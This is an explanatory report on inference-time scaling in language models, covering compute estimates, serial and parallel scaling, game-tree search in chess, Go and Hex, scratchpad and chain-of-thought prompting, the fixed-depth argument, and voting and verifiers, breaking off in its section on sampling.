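# Scaling reasoning at inference time: how longer thinking became a second route to AI progress, and how much of it could be foreseen

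## What it means to spend more computation on an answer

Inference scaling means improving a language model's answers by having the trained model do more computation on each one. Most often the model writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. It can also attempt the same problem many times, with some procedure then choosing or combining the results. Until 2024, language models improved mainly because developers trained larger ones on more text. Since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, longer thinking has been a second route to better performance, above all in mathematics and programming.

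### Tokens and forward passes

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

The model is a neural network with billions of parameters, which are numbers fixed during training. To produce text, a computer runs the tokens so far through the network's layers and computes a probability for each possible next token. One such run is called a forward pass. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

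A forward pass takes roughly the same amount of computation whether the next token is a comma or a key step in a proof, so a model of the usual design applies more computation to a hard problem by producing more tokens. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, which lets it work through a long calculation in steps that build on earlier ones. Users often don't see these steps. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens but bills for them as output, so a user can pay for thousands of tokens to get a one-line answer.

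### Training compute and inference compute

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains in an appendix how to estimate the computation in a forward pass. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and only the parameters in that part are active. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

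Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, from a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI, works the rule through for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company has not published the model's size, so Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters, deliberately on the high side. An answer of 500 tokens, about a page, then costs

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ operations.

If the same model first writes 50,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, the cost is

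50,000 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁶ operations.

The short answer takes about one second of chip time on an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and the long one takes about 100 seconds. This assumes the chip runs at 10% of its peak speed, which Epoch AI thinks is typical for this work.

The rule of 2N per token omits attention, the step in which the network looks back over all the earlier tokens at each new one, and which takes more computation as the text grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the extra computation. For a 100-billion-parameter model of ordinary proportions, attention adds less than half a per cent on a 500-token text and roughly 40% on a 50,000-token one. That brings the long answer to about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, though newer designs have reduced the computation attention needs. The rule is still good enough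 for comparisons across factors of ten and a hundred.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to make the correct next token more probable. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6N operations per token of training text. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying scaling, still uses this factor of six. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 10²³ operations, as many as the model would need to generate about eight billion 500-token answers.

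A developer trains a model once but runs it for every answer, so longer reasoning increases the share of computation used for inference. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A service answering a billion messages a day, the figure Epoch AI cites for ChatGPT, would need nearly 14 years to use that much computation at 10¹⁴ operations per message. If longer reasoning raised this to 10¹⁶ operations per message, the service would need 50 days.

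Models don't write 50,000 tokens for every query, and how many more tokens reasoning models use than standard ones depends heavily on the question. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports a comparison on multiple-choice questions in which standard models used 37.7 tokens on average and reasoning models used 543.5 more, about fifteen times as many in total. When Epoch AI informally put five everyday questions to OpenAI's models, the ratio was about 2.5.

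Developers can also shift computation between training and inference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the usual recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that developers also blur the line between training and inference when they have a model reason at length and then train on the results. Here "training compute" includes that reasoning, because it happens before anyone uses the new model. "Inference compute" means only the compute a trained model uses to produce an answer.

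### Serial and parallel scaling

A model can use more inference compute in two basic ways. Serial scaling extends one line of reasoning, so that later steps can use and correct earlier ones. Parallel scaling runs several independent attempts, then chooses among them or combines them. It can choose by majority vote on the final answer or by using a verifier (a program or second model that judges whether an answer is right).

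Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes both serial and parallel scaling in one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With serial scaling, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. To test parallel scaling, Anthropic sampled the equivalent of 256 attempts at each question in GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and used a learned scoring model to pick the answer. Claude scored 84.8% this way. Each attempt was limited to 64,000 thinking tokens, so a single question could use as many as 16 million.

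For some problems, one long attempt is worth far more than many short ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model gets a list of links between numbered points and must say which of two targets connects to a starting point. In their hardest version, the route runs through a chain of junctions, each with a short path and one twice as long, and nothing at the junction shows which is which. A long attempt leaves room for some wrong guesses, but in a short attempt the model has to guess right at most junctions. With many junctions it almost never does, so its final answer is hardly better than a coin toss. In a simplified mathematical model of the task, they proved that the number of short attempts a majority vote needs grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Experiments with small purpose-trained models and with a 32-billion-parameter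 reasoning model also showed a range in which a small cut in length required a large increase in attempts to compensate.

The task was designed to need many sequential steps, so it proves that such problems exist, but not how common they are. Parallel scaling also has advantages. The attempts can run at the same time, so the wait is short, and each token takes less computation because each text is shorter. An early mistake in one attempt also doesn't affect the others.

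Many systems mix the two. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, treat search over unfinished attempts as a separate kind, in which a program scores partial solutions, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Its particular risk is dropping every path to the right answer, after which no further computation will find it. They also object to comparing methods by a single "budget", because the same number of tokens has different effects under different procedures, and more computation may not help at all. If the scoring model is flawed, a larger pool of attempts is more likely to include a wrong answer that it scores highly.

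### Two kinds of curve

A scaling law for training is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources its developer put in. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came, the higher the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, which means that each doubling cuts it by a constant percentage. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Such a decline cannot go on for ever, because text is never fully predictable, and Hoffmann and colleagues put a floor into their formula, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

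loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as much computation, split evenly between model size and data, would lower that to about 1.87. Such formulas are more reliable for deciding how to divide computation between size and data than for predicting the loss of much larger training runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this formula on training runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its errors grew as the gap in computation widened.

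Studies of inference scaling usually plot something else, the share of test questions a model gets right. The typical pattern there is a log-linear gain, a roughly constant number of percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation. An invented example:

| Computation per question | Accuracy | Extra computation for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40% | |
| 10 units | 50% | 9 units |
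| 100 units | 60% | 90 units |
| 1,000 units | 70% | 900 units |

These figures form a straight line and look like steady progress on a chart whose horizontal axis goes up in powers of ten, as in OpenAI's charts for o1, but the right-hand column shows what the customer pays. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) makes this point at length and adds that brute force is expected to produce exponentially rising costs, so a straight line on such a chart cannot by itself show that a model reasons well.

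A simplified case helps explain why brute force behaves this way. Suppose a model's solutions vary in quality along a bell curve, and a perfect judge keeps the best. On average, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical attempt, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that in general the gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts. It also suggests that serial thinking might do better, since it can open up approaches that repetition cannot.

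If the straight-line trend in the table continued, accuracy would reach 100% at a million units and an impossible 110% at ten million, so the line has to bend. Over a wide enough range, the curve is S-shaped. It is flat while the questions are out of reach, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. Forethought notes that results from simple repeated sampling look close to straight between about 20% and 80%. A test in that range gives little indication of where the curve will level off, which may be well below 100% if some questions are beyond the model however long it works.

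The curve also differs between models. A better model can reach the same accuracy with less computation, gain more from each tenfold increase, or level off at a higher accuracy. Prices fall as well. Forethought, drawing on Epoch AI's estimates, calculates that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut costs by a factor of about four a year, though whether inference will follow the trend is highly uncertain. At that rate, reaching the 60% in the table would cost as much in a little over three years as reaching the 40% costs now.

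### What counts as having foreseen it

In hindsight, it is easy to find someone who thought machines would do better if they thought for longer. This report therefore counts a statement as foresight only if it came before the event, was specific enough that it could have been wrong, and rested on a reason that turned out to be right. The last condition is the strictest. It excludes forecasters who were right by luck, because they have no method that anyone could use again.

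Five features of inference scaling need separate verdicts:

| Feature | What someone had to say beforehand |
|---|---|
| Direction | A trained model will answer better if it spends more computation on the question |
| Shape | How fast the gains will come, and where they will level off |
| Working method | Which procedure will turn the extra computation into better answers |
| Timing | Roughly when this will become a main source of progress |
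| Size and cost | How large the gain will be, and what an answer will cost |

Direction is the easiest of these to get right, because the only question is whether longer thinking helps, and everyday experience of human thinking suggests that it does.

The history of training shows why a prediction can pass on some conditions and fail on others. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had the direction right and the shape roughly right, but the method wrong. They advised spending most of a larger budget on a bigger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text for ten times the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, and they traced part of the error to a training schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had kept fixed for runs of every length. They also predicted that they could do better than Gopher, an earlier model of 280 billion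 parameters, by using the same computation to train a model a quarter of the size on over four times as much text. They trained it, and it beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their prediction was right on direction, shape and method.

Forecasts of timing are rarer, because they are easier to get wrong. An essay that Epoch AI published in 2025 gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove mathematical theorems better than top human mathematicians. To meet that standard, an AI given any statement would have to find a correct proof or disproof within 30 days more often than any individual mathematician could. The essay reasoned that computers can check proofs with little computation, which provides the plentiful feedback that training by trial and error needs. Readers can judge the forecast's date and its reasoning separately, but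 they can't judge it on cost because it gave no price per theorem.

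## Early evidence, to 2022: game-playing programs and models that write out their steps

Chess programs used extra computation to find better moves decades before large language models existed. A game-playing program can play the move it initially rates best, or it can look ahead before choosing. Researchers measure how much looking ahead helps by having a version that does it play against one that doesn't.

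### Search in chess, Go and poker

Researchers usually measure playing strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four, and one rated 400 points above wins about ten in eleven.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had copies of the chess program Belle play each other, differing only in how far ahead they looked. Each extra ply, meaning one more move by one side, added roughly 200 rating points on average, though less at greater depths. Since each extra ply also multiplies the number of positions to examine several times over, the rating rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used.

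AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2016, combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined, estimates who is winning there, and updates its estimate for every move along the path. After repeating this many times, it plays the move it has examined most. Without search, AlphaGo's move-choosing network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program. With search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the leading Go programs of the time. A version that spread the search over many more machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of games.

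DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, gives the cleanest comparison of play with and without search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, and the same network without search had a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind should win about one game in 200,000. This gap understates what search contributed, because the network had learned by imitating the moves that search selected during training.

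Poker is harder to search because players can't see each other's cards. In 2015 four professionals beat Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that relied mostly on a strategy computed in advance. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built its successor, Libratus. While playing a hand, Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, and in January 2017 it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands. In a 2024 talk Brown, by then at OpenAI, said that about 20 seconds of thinking per hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Nobody trained such a model, so the figure is an extrapolation. Because Brown gave it seven years after the match, the match itself is better evidence of what people could have known early.

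### Jones's exchange rate

These results showed that search helped, but not how much training compute it could replace. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex suits the purpose because a researcher can make it harder by enlarging the board.

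Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using a fast version of AlphaZero, the general form of DeepMind's method. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair. To anchor the ratings, Jones assigned zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time, very little by the field's standards.

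Playing strength followed an S-shaped curve as training computation increased. It stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part of the curve, an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. A formula fitted to the results on small boards predicted the results on larger ones.

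Jones then varied the amount of search at play time. All the agents had trained with a search of 64 nodes, a node being one position in the tree of possible moves. On the 9×9 board, they played with searches of one to 512 nodes. Strength again followed an S-shaped curve as play-time compute increased, and training and play-time compute could replace each other at a steady rate. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the play-time compute needed to play equally well to about a fifteenth, until the search reached its minimum of one node.

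More search can also replace training at Jones's rate. A search of 512 nodes uses eight times the computation of one with 64, and is worth about six times the training. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a reanalysis of several such data sets, puts the computation per node at about 4.1 million operations for one of Jones's small networks, so the larger search adds about 1.8 × 10⁹ operations to each move. If the agent took 10¹⁵ operations to train, a mid-range figure for the 9×9 board, training it six times as long would take another 5 × 10¹⁵. The larger search therefore adds less computation than the extra training until the agent has played nearly three million moves.

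Jones had expected play-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised at how easily one could replace the other. Jones's explanation was that search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across every position the agent might meet.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out to Jones a toy model that gives the same two-thirds figure. In it, each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent therefore wins two-thirds of the time. If Hex works the same way, extra computation acts like the repeated sampling described earlier, but Jones treats the match as a possible coincidence.

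Later work supports parts of the result. The 2022 reanalysis accurately extrapolated the strength of one of Jones's networks from play-time compute alone. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. The training curve is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Hex, but the exchange rate still comes from one game on one board size.

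### Why the analogy with games was open to doubt

In April 2021, more than three years before o1, Jones published the direction and shape of the effect for the board game Hex, along with the rate at which inference compute could substitute for training compute. There were good reasons to doubt that any of this applied to language models.

Search in a game depends on exact rules. The rules specify which moves are legal and what position follows each one, so a program can look twenty moves ahead and still have the exact position. Every game also ends with a definite result, which the program can use to check its earlier estimates. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but the rules still list every legal bet, and the chips show who won. When someone asks a language model why a company failed, there are no rules for which sentence may follow which, and no final score to check the answer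 against.

The number of options is another difficulty. A 9×9 Hex board offers at most 81 moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step. Many of those alternatives are different wordings of the same thought, so a tree search could use up its whole budget on paraphrases.

Jones was cautious about generalizing even to other games, and wrote that the smoothness of the curves might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

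The analogy with games was stronger in programming and mathematics than in some other fields, because a computer can run code against tests and compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. These checks are similar to determining who won a game, though the tasks have no list of legal moves. A careful reader of the game results in 2021 could reasonably have expected extra thinking to help in these two fields first. The results were much less useful for predicting what that thinking would consist of, because nobody had an equivalent of the search tree for ordinary text.

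### GPT-3 users and the scratchpad

In the summer of 2020, users of GPT-3 found they could get the model to write out its steps. The earliest language-model examples in the writer Gwern's list of links on the subject, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, are anonymous posts on the message board 4chan. The posters were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and they got fictional characters to work through arithmetic in conversation. The list also includes two tweets of 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid, and a report from another user, blixt, that GPT-3 did better when it added an "internal monologue" in brackets.

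These reports were anecdotal, since the users picked their examples and did not compare success rates with and without the written steps. The idea was not new either. In 2017, Ling and colleagues had trained a model to write out its reasoning on mathematical word problems. The GPT-3 users found that a large general model could do this without special training, given the right prompt.

In *Show Your Work*, published in late 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether writing out steps helps a language model, and gave a reason why it might. They argued that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of computation before it must answer, however hard the problem is. They therefore let the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" first. To add 29 and 57, for instance, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that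 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

They trained models of up to a billion parameters on sums with one to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten digits as well. Models that answered directly failed completely on the longer sums. Models with a scratchpad got better at them as they grew larger. The method also helped on other tasks:

| Task | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
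| Evaluating polynomials, a few examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Evaluating polynomials, after training on the task | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Predicting the output of simple artificial programs, after training | 20% | 41.5% |

On programs that people had written, models needed many examples to learn to write out their steps well. With only 374 programming tasks to train on, scratchpad models got 5.1% of test tasks right, while models that answered directly got 10.3%. After Nye and colleagues added some 17,000 programs that a model had generated, the scratchpad models reached 17.3% and the direct ones fell to 5.1%. With still more data, the scratchpad models reached 26.6%.

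Nye and colleagues tested whether the scratchpad models had learned addition better because they trained on worked solutions, which contain more information than bare answers. They took models trained with a scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly. The earlier training gave no significant benefit, which suggests that the gain came largely from writing the steps at the time of answering.

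Nye and colleagues allowed the model at most 512 tokens of output in their experiments. As a next step, they proposed reinforcement learning that would reward the model for a correct answer, with a smaller reward the more scratchpad tokens it used. Developers later trained reasoning models in a similar way. But Nye and colleagues wanted to keep the working short, and did not suggest that much longer working might be worth the extra computation.

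### Chain-of-thought prompting

A month later, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the largest models didn't need the training. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out in ordinary sentences, and added a new question at the end. The model then wrote out its reasoning for the new question in the same style. For comparison, they also used prompts that gave example questions with only their answers.

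The main test was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. These are some of the results, as the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
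| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

LaMDA and PaLM were Google's own models. PaLM scored 56.9%, beating the previous record of 55% set by a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems and paired with a verifier.

The smallest models did worse when they wrote out steps, because their reasoning was fluent but illogical. Wei and colleagues conclude that the method helps only from about 100 billion parameters, but their own figures put the threshold lower, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score. A researcher who tried the method on a model with a few billion parameters would have seen scores fall and might well have dropped it. Small Hex boards had predicted results on large ones, but as Wei and colleagues say, nobody could have predicted this method's success by extrapolating from small models alone.

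The PaLM rows also allow a rough comparison between writing out steps and scaling up the model. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 8.3 points when the models answered directly, while having the smaller model write out its steps added 20.3. The smaller model can write nearly nine tokens with the computation the larger one uses for a single token.

The gains depended on how many steps a problem needed. On word problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without written steps. On MultiArith, a set of problems with several operations, writing out the steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, the gain was under two points.

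Wei and colleagues also tested why the extra text helped. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, so that it produced more tokens without any reasoning in them. LaMDA scored 6.4% on GSM8K this way, against 6.5% when it answered directly. In another variant, the model gave its reasoning after the answer, and scored 6.1%. So the benefit came from writing useful intermediate results before the answer, not from extra tokens alone or from the examples helping the model access relevant knowledge.

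A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did away with the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it a second time for the final answer. With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, accuracy on MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Their GSM8K results separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the steps:

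| | Answer only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 15.6% | 48.7% |

Adding eight examples raised scores by 5 to 8 points, and having the model write out its steps raised them by 30 or more. The model already had most of the ability, but ordinary prompts did not bring it out.

Some of the paper's other gains are less reliable, because the score for direct answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answers scored 12.7% with one wording and 54.3% with another. Step-by-step answers scored between 52% and 55%, so the 42-point gain seen with the first wording disappears with the second. On CommonsenseQA, written steps lowered the score with both wordings. The MultiArith and GSM8K results hardly changed with the wording.

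### Why written steps help: the fixed-depth argument

Nye and colleagues had argued informally that a model with a fixed number of layers can't do enough work in one pass. In 2023 two groups of theorists proved formal versions of this claim for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models.

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. At each layer, the computation at each position can use the previous layer's results from that position and earlier ones. A longer input therefore adds more parallel work, but the number of steps that must run one after another is still set by the number of layers. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers to process a ten-word question as a thousand-word one.

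Shuffling cups shows why this matters. Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and the model reads a list of instructions for rearranging them. It has to say how the cups end up:

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and second cups | B A C D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and fifth cups | E D A C B |
| Swap the first and third cups | A D E C B |

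Each instruction is a permutation, and carrying out the whole list means composing the permutations in order. Working through them one at a time takes as many steps as there are instructions. A network that works in parallel can take a shortcut by combining the first instruction with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and so on. It then combines the results in pairs, and repeats until one permutation is left. A list of 1,024 instructions shrinks to 512, then to 256, and after ten rounds to one.

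The shortcut saves many rounds, but it still needs one more each time the list doubles in length, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't use it on lists beyond some length. Most specialists believe that no shortcut can handle lists of every length in a fixed number of rounds. In technical terms, they believe that the complexity class TC⁰ (roughly, what circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute) is smaller than NC¹ (what circuits can compute if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length). The mathematician David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can compose arbitrarily long lists of such permutations in a single pass.

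The model can solve this problem by writing down the arrangement after each instruction, as in the right-hand column above. To produce the next line, it needs only the last line and one instruction, which is a small, fixed amount of work. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom of the network and passes through all the layers again. For 1,000 instructions, the model writes about 5,000 tokens, so with 96 layers the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from 96 layers to about 480,000.

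The same reasoning helps explain why a row of dots did not improve LaMDA's answers. A dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so feeding it back in as input carries no result forward. The dots allow more computation in parallel, but they don't add to the number of steps the network can do in sequence.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, assuming the standard conjectures of complexity theory and a slightly idealised transformer:

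| Number of written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which excludes the cups |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the cups, through n changes |
| About n² | Also decide whether a route of one-way links leads from one point to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is itself a fixed power of n |

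The logarithmic number of steps in the second row would take little extra computation, about ten steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, but Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem where so few would help. For problems like the cups, the number of steps has to grow in proportion to the problem's length. They add that the long chains in the last row would probably be impractical to run on a large model.

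Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, reached a similar conclusion for school mathematics. They studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime to avoid decimals. They proved that a transformer of any fixed depth cannot answer sufficiently long problems directly unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length. If the transformer writes out its working in the usual notation, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, however long the problem. They stress that direct answering fails because the work is hard to divide into parts that can run at the same time, even though the total amount of computation is modest.

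They also trained small transformers on these two tasks and on two standard programming exercises. Accuracy mostly stayed below 60% when the models did not write out their steps. Models that did write them out learned to solve the problems and could handle longer ones than they had trained on.

These theorems don't explain every failure of a real model. They apply to problems of unlimited length, and a fixed number of layers can be enough for very long problems. If each round of the pairing shortcut took two layers, 96 layers would allow 48 rounds, enough for more than 200 trillion instructions. When GPT-3 gets a short problem wrong in one pass, the more likely reason is that it didn't learn the shortcut in training. Written steps then help because each one is simple and familiar from human text. The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.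 One of Kojima and colleagues' tests was a cup game of this kind with three objects, where guessing gives 33%. Their model scored 31.3% when it answered directly and 52.4% when it wrote out its steps, while following the procedure correctly would have given 100%.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and that transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any computer program.

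### What was known in 2022, and what was missing

By the middle of 2022, anyone following this research had strong evidence that language models answer multi-step questions better when they write out their reasoning. They also had a sound explanation of why, which Nye and colleagues had published before most of the evidence appeared. The formal proofs, which came a year later, made that explanation more precise.

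Jones had varied play-time compute over a factor of 512, but Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues only compared results with and without written steps. Those two points did not give a curve or show what ten times as much writing would do. The prompt gave little control over length. A model wrote about as much as its examples did, reached an answer and stopped.

Pushing a model to write more soon stopped helping. When prompted models wrote at greater length, they tended to repeat themselves or drift off the problem, and they seldom went back to correct a mistake. Without correction, a longer chain is more likely to contain an error. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 100 steps without error 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they asked PaLM to join the last letters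 of the words in a name. Given examples with two-word names, it was almost always right on other two-word names, but it scored 94.8% on three-word names and 63.0% on four-word names.

Writing more steps would also not have fixed the most common failures. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, 46% were correct apart from a small slip, such as a calculation error or one missing step. In the other 54%, the model had misunderstood the problem or lost coherence, and continuing from a misreading does not help.

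Game-playing programs improved smoothly with more computation, but they depended on exact rules. Language models could work through problems in ordinary text by writing out their steps, but there was no way to keep using more computation to extend that reasoning. In 2022, researchers who wanted to use more computation on a question mostly sampled many chains of thought in parallel, then took a vote among the answers or used a verifier to choose one.

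## Sampling, search and checking, 2021 to mid-2024

Sampling many attempts at a problem helps only if at least one is right and some procedure can pick it out. Between 2021 and mid-2024, picking out a right attempt proved much harder than generating one.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds, called coverage, is

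coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, coverage is about 87%, so a model that fails 49 times in 50 will usually produce at least one right answer in a hundred attempts. It needs 35 attempts for an even chance of a right answer and 228 for a 99% chance.

Coverage turns into accuracy only if something can recognise the right answer, and a majority vote often can't. Suppose 2% of attempts give the right answer, 10% give the same wrong answer because of a tempting misreading, and the rest are scattered. Among 100 attempts, the right answer gets about two votes and the misreading about ten. The vote then does worse than a single attempt, and adding attempts makes it worse still. Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, even if it is well short of half:

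| Right answer | Commonest wrong answer | Vote among 100 attempts is right | Coverage of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of attempts | 20% of attempts | about 9 times in 10 | almost 100% |
| 2% of attempts | 10% of attempts | less than 1 time in 100 | 87% |

### Verifiers and votes

A trained verifier can in principle find a rare right answer that a vote would miss. At OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, turned to verifiers after a discouraging extrapolation. They had trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, which they created for the paper. If the trend with size continued, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. Their alternative had four steps:

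1. Train a model, the generator, briefly on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each of those problems, and mark each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict from the text of a solution how likely it is to be right.
4. For a new problem, generate 100 solutions and return the one the verifier scores highest.

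A generator and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each together slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues judged the gain about equal to that from a thirtyfold increase in model size. The method saves training compute but uses more at inference, because writing 100 solutions and running the verifier on them takes roughly seven times as much computation as one answer from the larger model.

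Accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the generator still worked well, and suspected that verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

Voting needs no second model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write 40 chains of thought for each question and took the commonest final answer. They expected this to work because different correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. These are their results on GSM8K:

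| Model | One chain of thought | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3, a later version | 60.1% | 78.0% |

PaLM's 74.4% with voting can't be fairly compared with the 55% that the largest GPT-3 reached with a verifier, because PaLM was also a larger and newer model. Voting could not help where a model was never right. For example, UL2 scored zero on the last-letter task with four-word names, with or without voting. Voting also requires short answers that can match exactly, which rules out essays and most proofs.

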